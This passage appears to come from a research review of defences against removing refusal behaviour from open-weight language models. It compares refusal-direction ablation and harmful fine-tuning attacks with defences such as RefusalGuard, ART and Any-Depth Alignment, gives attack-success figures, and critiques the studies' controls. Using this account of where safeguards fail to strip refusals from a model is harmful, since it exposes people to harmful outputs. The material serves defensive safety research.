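In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained three models to refuse without the refusal direction. They used 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 150 harmless requests that look risky. About half the time a model processed harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from its activations and still trained it to refuse. They recomputed the direction every few steps because training changes it.

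The team also trained control versions on the same examples without removing the direction. They then removed the direction from every version and measured the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges:

| Model | Original | Control | Trained with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
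| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In the control, extra refusal examples barely helped Llama but halved the success rate in Gemma. Removing the direction during training made a large further difference in all three families. This suggests that ordinary safety training lets a model rely heavily on one signal, although its activations contain others that it could learn to use. Three other forms of adversarial training, which disturbed the prompts or activations differently, left success rates between 37% and 67%.

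Two sample answers from Llama suggest that retraining also made its refusals depend less on their opening words. With the direction removed, both the original and the retrained model opened in a cheerful, cooperative tone. The original then complied, but the retrained model refused.

However, Yu and colleagues don't state whether they computed a new direction for each finished model. If they reused an old one, the training may only have moved refusal to a different direction, which a new search could find. They also tested only the removal of a single direction, and a model that resists this may still be easy to edit in another way, as Olmo 3.1 was in Young's study.

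### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, much as Labunets proposed for repetitive openings. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each answered instead with a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical reason for it. Another 5,711 ordinary instructions helped preserve the models' usefulness.

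They then searched for a new direction in each model, choosing the one whose removal lowered refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. The refusal rates before and after removal were:

| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

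Refusal fell by 3 to 9 percentage points with the new training and by 78 to 80 points without it. A second classifier gave similar results, with refusal rates of 89% to 95% for the edited versions of the retrained models. The new search makes this a fairly demanding test of single-direction removal.

The experiment doesn't establish that the longer wording caused the improvement, because Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a control on short refusals to the same requests. Yu and colleagues' control in Gemma shows that extra refusal examples alone can help considerably.

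The scoring may also overstate how well the defence works, because the study counted responses the judge labelled safe as refusals. A model that gave only the neutral overview and never declined would therefore be counted as refusing. Incoherent answers could also count as safe, and 11% of the retrained Llama's answers were incoherent after the edit.

The paper measures the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and argues that the defence works because this distance shrinks less after removal. In Llama 2, the distance fell from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the retrained one. But the retrained model ended with the smaller distance and still refused 93% of requests, compared with 21% for the original, so the distance alone can't explain why refusal survived.

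Removing the direction lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points in the retrained Llama and smaller Qwen models, compared with about 1 point in their originals. This fits the idea that longer refusals tie refusal more closely to general ability, although the larger Qwen model lost only half a point.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, tries to stop fine-tuning from disturbing a model's refusal directions. It finds several of these directions in the original model, freezes the weights, and trains small edits to the activations instead. If *h* is an activation before an edit and *h′* is the activation after it, training minimises

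task loss + λ · average of ‖*P*(*h′* − *h*)‖².

Here *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty on that part. Edits in other directions carry no penalty.

Asif and Amiri compared RefusalGuard with two earlier defences that also act on activations. Circuit Breakers diverts the activations that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend pushes the activations for safe and unsafe behaviour apart. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which raised attack success to roughly 70% or more in undefended models, the rates across three benchmarks were:

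| Model | Circuit Breakers | RepBend | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30–35% | 17–21% | 2–7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25–30% | 13–18% | 1–3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22–27% | 11–15% | 1–2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23–28% | 12–16% | 1–3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20–25% | 9–13% | 1–2% |

The defences ranked in the same order in all three families, so their relative benefit does not seem to depend on the developer.

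A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B alone, is more informative about why fine-tuning removes refusal. Asif and Amiri raised λ in steps from 0 to 0.5, and attack success fell from 41% to 27%, 17%, 12%, 9% and finally 7%, its rate before fine-tuning. Movement along the refusal directions therefore seems to be part of how fine-tuning removes refusal. But the penalty might also work simply by making it harder for the edits to learn anything. Applying the same penalty to an equal number of random directions would test this, but the paper doesn't report this control.

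RefusalGuard protects a model only if the person fine-tuning it chooses to use it, so it can't stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. It could help a firm customise a model safely. After harmless training on mathematics, medicine or general instructions, attacks on Llama succeeded 4% to 6% of the time with RefusalGuard and 33% to 40% with LoRA. For Gemma 2 2B, which Asif and Amiri trained only on mathematics, the rates were 5% to 7% and 39% to 46%, respectively.

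### Detecting harm after refusal is gone

The defence in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) checks answers as the model writes them, without changing the model's weights. Chat models mark the start of each answer with a few fixed tokens. The defence reinserts these tokens at intervals, and a simple classifier reads the activations at those tokens. If the classifier detects harm, the defence stops the answer.

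Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on unmodified Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, and it caught nearly every answer that already began with harmful text. The only fine-tuned models they tested were Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B. After harmful fine-tuning, the defence still caught about 90% of such answers in Gemma and nearly all in Llama.

They also tested a training defence called deep alignment, which teaches a model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of Gemma 2 with this defence fell from 90% to 10% on answers that began with 100 tokens of harmful text. Extending refusal beyond the first few tokens did not make it durable in this model.

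The classifier's success fits Lee and colleagues' evidence that models can still detect harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. But the check helps only if it stays on, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls an open-weight model can switch it off.

### Does protection carry over?

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that models trained to withstand harmful fine-tuning can still lose their refusals through other methods (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*).

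They also tested the reverse, whether a defence against direction removal protects against fine-tuning. Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates direction removal during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. In Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning's success rate was 77% with or without ART.

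This makes sense because fine-tuning does not depend on one direction, so it can still teach a model to stop refusing even if the model has learned to refuse without that direction.

Kuo and colleagues then combined ART with TAR, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning during training. TAR alone had cut fine-tuning's success rate to 50%. With both defences, fine-tuning succeeded on 43% of requests and direction removal on 67%. One model can therefore have both kinds of protection, but each is only partial. Kuo and colleagues argue that defences will remain exploitable as long as the harmful knowledge stays in the weights.

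ART's 65% isn't comparable with the 10% that Yu and colleagues achieved in Llama 3 8B, because Kuo and colleagues try several edits and count an attack as successful if any of them produces a harmful answer, which is a stricter test of the defence. ART also worked in a second family, lowering the success rate of direction removal in Gemma 3 1B from 93% to 49%. However, the comparison of both kinds of removal covers only Llama.

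None of the other defences was tested against both methods. Yu and colleagues and Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, and Asif and Amiri did not test RefusalGuard against direction removal. There is little reason to expect RefusalGuard to resist direction removal, because it preserves the directions that steering removes.

### What the defences cost

Researchers tested each of the main defences in at least two families, but measured the cost to usefulness in different ways:

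| Defence | Families tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the direction removed | Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma | MMLU fell 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose 0.4 in Gemma; Mistral answered 4 points fewer harmless requests that look risky |
| Longer refusals | Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | MMLU fell 0.6 to 1.3 points |
| RefusalGuard | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | Mathematics scores were 9 to 10 points lower than with LoRA after harmful training, and 2 to 4 points lower after mathematics training |
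| Any-Depth Alignment | Llama 2, Gemma 2 (after fine-tuning) | Wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of answers on any of eight harmless benchmarks in Gemma 2 |
| ART | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Gemma refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none |

Training against direction removal appears to do little harm by these measures, apart from ART's extra refusals. But MMLU can miss damage to other abilities, as it did in Young's tests of edited models. It also doesn't measure the drawback of longer refusals, which give users more to read whenever the model declines.

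RefusalGuard's effect on task performance is less certain than the table suggests. Asif and Amiri define exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, but several of their models score higher on exact match than on accuracy in mathematics. That should be impossible if both measures grade the same answers.

Resistance to fine-tuning can come with a far larger loss of general ability. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. That loss may also make the model harder to fine-tune for any purpose, so some of its resistance may not be specific to refusal.

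### How durable is durable?

A defence against fine-tuning can appear durable in one test and fail in another that differs only slightly. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning failed under simple variations of it.

The choice of test requests can matter just as much. After 1,000 steps of harmless instruction training, Any-Depth Alignment still caught more than 99% of the Gemma 2 answers that began with 100 tokens of harmful text. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of fine-tuned model with disguised requests, one type of disguise got past the defence 44% of the time, up from 2% before fine-tuning. In Llama 2, that disguise succeeded only 4% of the time after the same training, so this failure did not transfer between the two families.

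Even within one paper, a defence's results can vary severalfold. Asif and Amiri's main comparison gives an attack success rate of 1% to 2% for RefusalGuard on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. In a separate experiment that tracked the same model through training, apparently also on ten harmful examples, the rate ended at 12%. That rate was already 7% before any fine-tuning, so the two experiments probably used different test requests or scoring.
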